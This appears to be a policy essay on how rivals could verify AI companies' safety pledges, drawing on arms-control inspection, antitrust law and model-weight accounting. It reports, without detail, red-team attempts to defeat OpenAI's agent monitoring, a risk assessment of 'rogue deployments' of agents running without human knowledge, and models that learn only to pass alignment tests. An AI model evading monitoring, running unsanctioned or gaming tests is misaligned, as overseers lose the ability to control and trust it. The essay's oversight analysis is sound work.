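*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, both supported Amodei's plan within hours. OpenAI has also allowed a narrower exercise, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents. In October METR reported that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

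A METR employee had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in the spring and had also found new vulnerabilities. Such attacks test whether an agent that tried to evade monitoring would succeed. The provision on internal monitoring, as drafted, does not cover this, and complete monitoring records show only that a company is watching its agents.

Judging by METR's public list of partners, Google and Meta have let evaluators in only for pilot risk assessments. METR also names OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon as participants in the pilots, but does not list xAI or SpaceX. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside the participating companies could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It drew on tests of models that the participants shared and on information they supplied. The participants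 could require redactions or withdraw for any reason, so a company that expected a bad result could have left before METR published it.

All four companies have promised under the Accord to hire external auditors, but the pledge doesn't specify how much access the auditors will get, so they may see much less than METR has. A company could meet the pledge by having a firm read documents for a week instead of embedding a team in its offices.

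### Checking claims or gathering evidence

Evaluators also disagree about what they should do once inside a company. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, set out principles in September 2026 under which evaluators confirm or refute specific claims by the developer. New START inspectors did much the same when they checked a declared warhead count. An AI company might claim that it had a monitoring record for every agent it ran in November, and an evaluator with access to the logs could check the claim and report only whether it was true. This would reveal few secrets, so the company would have less reason to redact the result.

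In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the industry is not ready for this. The companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. A model that scores well on an alignment test may have learned only how to pass it. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to produce much more evidence about these risks and to publish as much of it as they can.

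Cotra's objection is strong against claims such as "the risk is very low", which METR had to assess in its reviews. It is weaker against the four sample provisions, because most of them concern what a company did and when, such as how large a training run was or what date a waiting period began. The exception is whether a new model is "much stronger" than the last. METR's trouble with benchmarks suggests that evaluators would struggle to settle that question.

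A proposal from January 2026 concerns how much access evaluators need. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels, which they match to standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
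| AL1 | Black-box: send questions and read answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: limited access to the model's internal calculations | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Evaluators need enough time as well. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas more than 20 business days would let them design tests for a particular model and rerun any that went wrong. Deeper access also poses a risk to the company. For instance, an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

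The levels would help the parties specify a pre-release test. METR's ten days of API access to Opus 5.5 look closest to AL1, and an agreement could require AL2 for any model that its maker had declared much stronger. But the levels fit the autumn assessment badly. METR had no hands-on access to the unreleased models, which would put it below AL1 on the first measure, but it had months of access to the people and records around them. Access to people and records is worth more for checking the waiting period and internal monitoring, because testing a model cannot establish which engineers used it in October.

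Even generous access does not guarantee useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. She also warned that testing only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Rivals comparing two companies' pre-release tests would therefore need to know that the testers had used the same methods on complete products.

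### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. The essay appeared four days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as an example.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which are their main product. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic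 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

The essay also objects that METR had only about 35 employees, not all of them evaluators, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can simply ask METR to leave. Gyges would have preferred a contract that gave a professional auditor enforceable oversight powers.

The best evidence of METR's independence is what it has published. In May it wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion about automated research, and in November that Anthropic might have passed its own warning threshold. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have written neither. But in both cases METR agreed that the risk was low, so the findings did Anthropic little harm. Nobody yet knows how METR would handle a finding that could stop a release.

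Cotra also suggests that evaluators publish their evidence and methods so that outsiders can judge them for themselves, which would make it hard for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The November redactions removed much of this protection, because readers who doubted METR's judgement could not examine the evidence behind it.

Evaluators good enough to assess a frontier AI company are people it would like to hire, often for far more than a nonprofit can pay. This can create conflicts of interest. A member of METR's assessment team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR partly addressed the conflict by disclosing it and having a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. An agreement could bar evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after inspecting it, though some people would then decline to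 become evaluators.

Gyges's point about staffing looks right for now. The autumn assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work and covered one broad question. Assessing four provisions at six companies would take many times that. METR's new funding will help it grow, and Accenture could supply people faster, but Accenture's business depends on the spread of AI.

METR has conceded part of the objection about power, acknowledging that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The October terms let it publish without Anthropic's approval but do not appear to give it a right to stay at the company.

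### The evaluator and the treaty inspector

A New START inspector and a METR evaluator can both enter buildings closed to other outsiders, but their positions differ in almost every other respect that matters to a rival.

| | New START inspector | METR evaluator at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The rival government | METR chooses its staff, but Anthropic chose METR |
| Who can expel them | The host government, which risks losing its own inspections | Anthropic, which risks its reputation |
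| What they may ask for | Whatever the treaty lists | Anything, but Anthropic can refuse |
| Who receives the report | Both governments | The public, after Anthropic's redactions |

The weakest point of this arrangement is how little a company might lose by expelling its evaluators. When Russia stopped American inspections, it also lost its own access to American bases. If Anthropic expelled METR, it would lose no information about OpenAI or Google. It would get some bad press, which might deter a company that markets itself on safety but would matter less to other companies.

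New START inspectors gave their government full details that the public could not see, and the government could act on them. METR's reports have the advantage of being public, but they give conclusions without the most important evidence, so OpenAI learns no more about Anthropic from them than a journalist does.

The information OpenAI does get could even make matters worse. If it reads that its competitor is improving twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, it has a reason to hurry. It still does not know whether Anthropic kept a promise, which is the one thing that might persuade it to hold back. Cotra reports that companies have tried to share safety evidence privately and found it very difficult, so public reports remain the main way they learn about one another's work.

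Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who reviews several rival companies can accidentally pass know-how between them, and METR has worked with at least five. METR's precautions include giving each unreleased model an animal codename and letting only the researchers assigned to a model see its output (METR 2026). Outsiders could also steal secrets from an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, in one case trying to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator embedded in six companies would be a much more attractive target than METR was then.

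An agreement could require embedded evaluators to give every party a dated statement on whether the company had kept each provision, which METR has not yet had to do. OpenAI could act on such a statement about Anthropic without seeing any of the redacted evidence. It would have to trust the evaluators who signed the statement, and would probably trust them more readily if it had helped to choose them and Anthropic could not remove them.

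## The right to inspect

American inspectors in Russia had a right of entry because a treaty gave them one. METR has no such right at Anthropic, and a sceptic might argue that companies can never create one:

1. Treaty inspection rests on the consent of sovereign states, which trade access to their territory as equals.
2. A company has no sovereignty and therefore no such access to trade.
3. Companies therefore cannot have inspection regimes.

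States must consent to inspection, though they seldom do so as equals. Companies are not sovereign, but inspection can still apply to them, as it already does to thousands of chemical plants.

### Consent without equality

No general rule of international law obliges a state to admit foreign weapons inspectors, or even to limit its weapons. The International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. A state can usually withdraw its consent. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced a few days later that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice.

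Washington and Moscow traded access on equal terms, but many states have accepted unequal ones. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. Iraq accepted intrusive inspections in 1991 because it had just lost a war and the UN Security Council had made them a condition of the ceasefire.

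A company cannot sign a treaty, but it can promise in writing to give inspectors continuing access to its premises. Software makers routinely reserve the right to audit how customers use their programs, and clothing brands reserve the right to inspect their suppliers' factories. Unlike a state, a company must also admit inspectors when the law orders it to.

### How a treaty reaches a private plant

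The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, not companies. A state that joins consents to inspections on its territory, and Article VII requires it to pass laws that bind the people and firms there. An OPCW inspector's access to a factory therefore depends on both the state's consent and its domestic law.

The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the domestic law to carry it out, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, until October 1998. Inspectors did not enter an American commercial plant until 2000. European governments complained that inspectors were visiting their companies but not their American competitors.

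The Act had to respect the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that government safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business whose owner objects. The 1998 Act therefore lets an owner refuse consent for any reason or none. For a routine inspection, officials can then get an administrative warrant by showing a judge that the treaty covers the plant and explaining how the plant was selected. They don't have to suspect the owner of anything. For a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

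The Act also protects business secrets. The government may not release a company's confidential information in response to a public records request. If an OPCW inspector leaks a secret, the company can sue the US government for damages, even though the inspector does not work for it. When the Senate approved the treaty, it also required that no sample taken in the United States leave the country for analysis. That reassured American companies, but it also prevents the OPCW from sending a suspicious sample to a foreign laboratory of its choice.

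Chemical companies helped shape these rules. During the 1980s their American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the treaty's negotiators, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. The association then lobbied the Senate to ratify. It did not want the industry associated with poison gas, and it also wanted to protect exports. The Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports.

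Domestic law alone could provide much of the authority to inspect AI companies. All six signers of the White House Accord have their headquarters in the United States, so Congress could order inspections of them without waiting for a treaty. The law would probably have to include a similar warrant procedure, because courts let inspectors enter without a warrant in only a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, and AI is not yet one of them.

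### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but gives nobody a right to inspect. Between 1995 and 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to randomly chosen sites and investigations of suspected violations. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would endanger national security and confidential business information without making cheating much easier to detect.

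The American drug industry had opposed the random visits for years. Its trade association, PhRMA, was willing to consider investigations of specific accusations, as long as the company controlled what the inspectors saw. The companies worried that a visitor could learn a production process from a plant's layout, or carry off a valuable microbe on a swab, which a competitor could then grow in any quantity. AI companies have the same worry about model weights.

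Drug companies were used to inspectors, however. The US Food and Drug Administration regularly visits their plants and can stop them from selling a product. The companies objected to inspectors who answered to an international body, some of whose members had drug industries of their own. AI companies may likewise accept an American agency more readily than a team that reports to their rivals.

The drug industry and American officials both helped to defeat the draft protocol. The officials wanted to protect their research on defences against biological weapons, and many of them doubted that visits would catch a cheat, since a small stock of microbes can be grown into a large one within days. But the industry also had little reason to accept inspectors. Chemical companies had helped to write the chemical weapons treaty and stood to lose exports without it, while the draft protocol offered drug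 companies no comparable incentive. Anyone who wants AI companies to support inspection should probably involve them early and put those that stay out at a disadvantage, though the companies involved might write rules that are too easy to satisfy.

### What a contract can do

Companies can do a good deal without any new law. Suppose the six signers of the Accord put the waiting period into a contract. An audit clause would give a named inspector the right to enter each company's offices and read its code records. An arbitration clause would send disputes to a private panel, which could include engineers and meet in confidence. American courts enforce nearly all arbitration awards, as do courts in the more than 170 countries that have joined the New York Convention of 1958. The contract could fix the damages for a violation in advance, so that nobody would have to prove what a month's head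 start was worth. Each company could also place money in escrow with a neutral bank, which would pay it out when the panel ruled.

States have very few ways to enforce a court's judgment against another state. Nicaragua won its case against the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1986, but the United States ignored the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. But if Meta turned an inspector away in breach of a valid contract, a judge could order it to admit the inspector and fine it for every day it refused.

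Contract damages are a weak deterrent when violations are hard to detect. American courts will enforce an agreed sum that is a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, but not one designed to punish. Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by breaking the waiting period, its rivals would lose the same amount, and inspectors would catch half of all violations. Damages would have to exceed $4 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. A court might allow only $2 billion, the size of the loss, so the company would expect to pay $1 billion for a gain of $2 billion. Better inspection would help more than a tougher penalty clause, because courts limit the damages but not the rate of detection.

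A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, and only until it expires. A new competitor, or one in China, would have no obligations under it unless it signed.

Even a promise made to the public can have some legal force, because American consumer law prohibits companies from deceiving their customers. In the autumn of 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into several AI companies that covers possible deception, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). A company that advertised a waiting period and secretly broke it could face a similar investigation. But Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, is sceptical of the current investigation because her successor has said that the president decides what the agency does.

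### Nuclear plant operators inspect one another

The best private precedent comes from the nuclear power industry. Nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies' plants typically spends two weeks at each site, watching staff work and reading records. The institute grades the plant from 1 to 5 and sends its report to the operator's chief executive. It does not publish the results, hoping that staff will speak more freely.

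The institute cannot close a plant or fine anyone. Operators take its findings seriously partly because it shares the grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Operators also face the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that stations its own inspectors at every plant and can shut one down.

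At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from other nuclear companies had little effect until the regulator made the plant's problems expensive. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. When the owner's recovery plans proved inadequate, the institute's president wrote a scathing letter about the company's leadership, and its top two executives left within months.

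Nuclear operators also have a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under federal law, if the damage from an accident at any American plant exceeds that plant's own insurance, every operator must contribute to the compensation, with a cap of more than $150 million for each reactor it owns. AI companies have no such arrangement. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had happened to it, but Anthropic did not have to pay for any of the damage. A mutual insurance fund for AI accidents would give companies a stronger reason to inspect each other properly, and would be well placed to pay the inspectors.

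The nuclear model, though, depends on companies not competing with each other, and AI companies do compete. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could tour a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would win customers. Offshore drilling is a fairer comparison, since oil companies compete and guard their technology. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, a presidential commission recommended an institute modelled on the nuclear one and independent of the industry's main lobby, the American Petroleum Institute, but the oil companies set up their safety centre inside that lobby.

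### Bank supervisors and a standards body for AI

Resident bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as the precedent for embedded evaluators, have far more power than METR. Federal examiners at a large American bank can demand almost any record. The bank cannot choose the examiners, edit their findings or send them away. It can show them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege in later lawsuits, whereas Anthropic removes privileged material from what METR publishes. If the bank ignores a problem, its supervisors can order changes, remove executives and ultimately cut it off from deposit insurance.

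Even so, examiners miss things. In 2012 about 65 federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase while its London traders ran up losses of more than $6 billion. The examiners missed the problem partly because the bank had not given them all the relevant information. Access also does little good if inspectors don't use their powers. Supervisors saw trouble coming at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve later concluded that its own staff had not acted forcefully enough.

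The proposed standards body for AI would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation whose power comes from statute. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to it. FINRA can demand documents and testimony, and it can fine or expel members. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

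An AI body founded by the companies alone would have none of these powers. A member that disliked a test result could resign and release the model anyway. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants failed tests to be reported outside the company and companies to be required to fix the faults. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would make outside evaluators compulsory. The Accord's text also suggests that it may eventually make sense to write the voluntary steps into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

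### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Antitrust law limits what companies can agree to by contract. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", so courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

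Arguing that an agreement improves safety may not protect it from antitrust law. A professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company would have to spend years in court to find out. It could owe triple damages if it lost, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government had decided not to.

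Exchanging plans can be unlawful even if nobody promises to slow down. If Google knows that OpenAI will not release a stronger model before June, it can delay its own or keep its prices up without fear of losing customers. The advance notices and registers that make verification easier would supply this kind of information.

An independent auditor reduces the danger, because each company could show it its plans in confidence and rivals would learn only whether the company had kept the agreement. Felstead discusses a scheme, based on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers then stop work on similar models. He considers it more defensible if each company has a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. One company's failed test would still hold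 back another's products.

A court can also infer a conspiracy when companies sign separate contracts with a go-between, if each signed because it knew that the others would. A federal appeals court did so in 2015, when it ruled that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers to raise the price of e-books. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, notes that the Justice Department recently filed statements in two cases, one of them about turkey producers, involving a third-party service that compares competitors' data.

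Verification adds to the legal risk. Felstead points out that firm commitments, duties to notify, checks and penalties for defection all help to prove that an agreement exists. A vague understanding between chief executives would be harder to prove in court but impossible to verify.

The four sample provisions differ a good deal in how exposed they would leave the companies:

| Provision | What the rivals would be agreeing to | Antitrust risk |
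|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | Not to train larger models | High, since it directly limits what they can make |
| Waiting period | To delay using a new model in development | High, since it postpones their next products |
| Pre-release test | To meet a common standard before selling | Moderate, since safety standards are common but this one could delay releases |
| Internal monitoring | To watch their own agents | Low, since it restricts no product |

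A 2004 law also helps the pre-release test. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying organisations that set standards through an open and balanced process, and it limits liability to single rather than triple damages for those that notify the government. The law does not protect the companies that take part in these organisations, so they could still be liable for using a standard to hold back a competitor.

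On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that Amodei's proposal and his rivals' public replies the same day amounted to an illegal agreement, which would make their subscriptions worth less. A signed contract with inspectors and damages would be much better evidence of an agreement than several executives' public endorsements of an idea, which are weak evidence.

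### What Washington has offered

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, which is true of internal monitoring but doubtful for a speed limit.

The Trump administration's antitrust officials have been skeptical of AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that lobby for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a blunter criticism, that the companies are trying to shut competitors out.

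Some members of Congress are more sympathetic. In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Much of the bill concerns sharing information about threats such as foreign attempts to copy American models, but one clause deals directly with pacing. It would exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain serious security risks. These include the loss of human control over a system, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such a loss much more likely. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the proposed restriction beforehand, but would not need its approval.

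In theory, the clause could cover the compute limit, the waiting period and the pre-release test. But if someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their purpose was commercial. A plaintiff would quote Amodei's remark that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase security risks overall, for instance by letting a Chinese developer catch up.

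An earlier version from June, the House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have given officials more power. It would have required the companies to notify the FTC as well, and ended their protection if either agency determined that they were behaving in an unreasonably anticompetitive way. Under the Senate bill, the attorney general has to prove the case to a judge. Gold reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill as well.

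Neither version clearly allows companies to punish a company that cheats. The harshest penalty available to the Accord's signers would be for Nvidia to stop selling chips to a company that broke the agreement or refused inspectors. That would look like a group boycott, which both versions exclude from the protection they give to information sharing. The separate clause on agreements to delay does not mention boycotts, but companies would take a large risk by relying on that omission.

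Most of the antitrust specialists whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. Several preferred guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One thought that a standards organisation could deal with the safety concerns under existing law. Another recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors.

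Guidance would help, but little exists. The agencies have withdrawn their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A public inquiry into replacing them took comments until April, according to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm. Individual rulings often take months, according to Just Security, and that is slow for an industry where METR thinks one leading company may have doubled its pace. Guidance also can't prevent a private lawsuit.

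A law requiring a waiting period would be better than an exemption or guidance. Felstead observes that companies obeying a legal mandate are not conspiring, so the law would remove most of the antitrust problem. Companies would not have to prove their motives were good, and the law would bind even those that refused to join. He doesn't expect Congress to pass such a law soon.

### The government above the companies

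Contracts between companies are easier to enforce than treaties between states. Usually only other states can punish a state that breaks a treaty, while a company that breaks a valid contract can lose its escrow deposit within weeks. But the companies' agreement lasts only as long as their government allows it. The Justice Department can ask a judge to block a deal between Anthropic and OpenAI, while nobody could order Washington and Moscow to stop inspecting each other.

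A president who thought the country was falling behind China could go further and use the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act allows the government to put its own orders ahead of a company's other commitments, and it protects the company from paying damages for promises it breaks by complying. Such an order might require a developer to use a new model for defence work during the waiting period. The Associated Press reports that President Trump has already rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

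The same Act could also help the companies, because it provides an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The Trump administration used this power in 2020 to let competing firms coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Officials take part in the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive method would work. A future administration might use the power for AI if it accepted that losing control of a model was a matter of national defence.

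If the companies had no sponsor in government, a cautious lawyer would steer them toward internal monitoring and pre-release tests run by an independent standards body. That would leave out the compute limit and the waiting period, the only two of the four provisions that would slow anyone down.

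## What can be counted

Even with a lawful agreement between the companies and a right of entry, inspectors would need something to count. Nobody can measure a country's military power directly, so arms negotiators limit a physical thing connected with it, known as an accountable item.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships, and the nuclear treaties of the 1970s capped launchers. Under New START, a heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although a B-52 could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. One significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each state to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, for research and other permitted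 purposes.

An accountable item is only a proxy for the danger, and often a rough one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that some critics think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of the IAEA's amounts. Governments have accepted such errors because they could at least check the numbers.

### What makes a good accountable item

A good accountable item is scarce, hard to hide, slow to make and closely tied to the danger. Plutonium has all four properties. Almost none exists in nature, it gives off radiation, and producing it takes a reactor and a chemical plant to separate it from the spent fuel. According to Baker, obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, while designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple.

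Inspectors can also do arithmetic with plutonium. For any period, the material unaccounted for at a plant is:

*opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The result should be close to zero, allowing for measurement error. If it is much larger, some material is probably missing, even if the inspectors don't know where it went.

Chemicals are less suitable because industry uses many of them in bulk. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A plant has to declare its phosgene only if it produces more than 30 tonnes a year. The Convention sets much lower thresholds for chemicals with few peaceful uses, so inspectors can concentrate on those.

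### Counting model weights

Model weights are closely tied to the danger because they determine most of what a model can do, but they do badly on the other three properties.

The first copy of a frontier model takes a huge training run to produce, but further copies cost almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive smaller than a paperback. If the drive is encrypted, an inspector who finds it can't tell whether it holds a model or other data. Storing the model requires none of the many chips needed to run it for millions of customers.

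Counting can reveal a theft of plutonium because the stock shrinks, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. Inspectors who find one copy therefore can't infer how many others exist. Companies have a commercial reason to limit copies, since a stolen model could help a competitor. Their security teams may keep good lists of the copies, but inspectors who use those lists are relying on the company's own declarations.

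A model can also change after an inspection, since a short training run may give it a new skill overnight. Comparing fingerprints would show that the file had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

Confirming that a file of weights is unchanged doesn't show how its owner uses it. The owner can use the same weights to answer a customer's tax question and to help design the next model. The waiting period would allow the first use and forbid the second.

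### Could a company prove it had destroyed a model?

An agreement might require a company to destroy a model that it had trained in breach of the compute limit. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union burned, crushed or blew up more than 2,600 missiles while the other side's inspectors watched. With a model, the parties would first have to agree on what destruction meant. The company could:

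- withdraw the model from use but keep the file;
- delete every copy of the finished weights;
- also delete whatever would let it rebuild the model cheaply, such as versions saved during training;
- keep the model but train it to lose a dangerous ability, which researchers call unlearning.

American regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The threat of a perjury charge gives such a statement some weight, but the person who signs it may not know about every copy.

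Technical checks cannot close this gap. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) defines what an honest company must do when users ask it to erase their data. It sets dishonest companies aside, since they could always keep secret copies. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) cautions that removing data from one store does not prove it is gone from backups, caches or saved versions of a model. It also covers the optimizer state, the running figures that training software keeps alongside the weights. Two models with identical weights but different optimizer states will learn differently if training continues, so a thorough deletion order would have to cover the optimizer state too.

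Unlearning is even harder to confirm. According to *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), an auditor can't compare a model's predictions or parameters before and after to determine whether it has unlearned a piece of data. The paper proposes that the developer supply a cryptographic proof that it followed an agreed procedure. The auditor must also be able to check that the developer did not put the data back later.

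*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) suggests that checking is more feasible for auditors who hold both the earlier and the later version of a model, because the change between them can reveal which known records the developer targeted. An ordinary customer has only the later version. The paper also notes that general damage to a model can look like successful forgetting. All this research concerns particular records in the training data. An ability such as hacking draws on a great many records, so confirming its removal would probably be harder.

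South Africa's government secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before inspectors arrived. The IAEA could still compare the remaining uranium with records of how much the country had produced, and it found no sign that any was missing. Inspectors couldn't use this method to check that a company had deleted an AI model, because deletion leaves no material to measure.

Companies would be wiser to promise not to run a forbidden model than to promise that no copy exists. Inspectors could check the fingerprints of models running at declared data centres against a list of permitted models. A hidden copy would remain a danger, but running it on a large scale would take chips that someone might notice.

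### Two scales for dual-use technology

Almost every technology that states have tried to control also has peaceful uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that what matters for arms control is how technologies differ on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on whether the two look alike, are made in the same way and are used in similar places, and on how fast an owner can convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating.

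Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses score high. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing may learn secrets about many others, so states are less willing to allow inspections.

A technology with low distinguishability and high integration falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspection to verify an agreement but find it too risky to allow. They tested the argument on 24 military technologies, some of which changed position over time. Drones, cyber weapons and satellites all ended up in the dead zone.

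AI is not among the 24, but Vaynman and Volpe discuss it in their conclusion and expect it to fall in the dead zone too.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian uses | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hard, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb | Low, because the technology is expensive and mostly kept apart from other activities | States accepted intrusive inspections |
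| Chemical | Hard, because weapons and ordinary products share ingredients and equipment | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | States accepted inspections, with limits that protect trade secrets |
| AI | Hard, because any sign of a system's purpose lies deep in its code | High in both, because so many other technologies will depend on it | Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts at control to fail |

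Vaynman and Volpe give modern biological weapons the same scores as chemical weapons on these scales, but put only biological weapons in the dead zone. Something besides the scores, such as drug companies' opposition to random visits, must help explain why only chemical weapons have inspectors.

A technology can also become easier to control. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in silos and using different rockets to launch spacecraft from well-known sites. American negotiators then stopped demanding inspections, which helped make the agreements of that decade possible.

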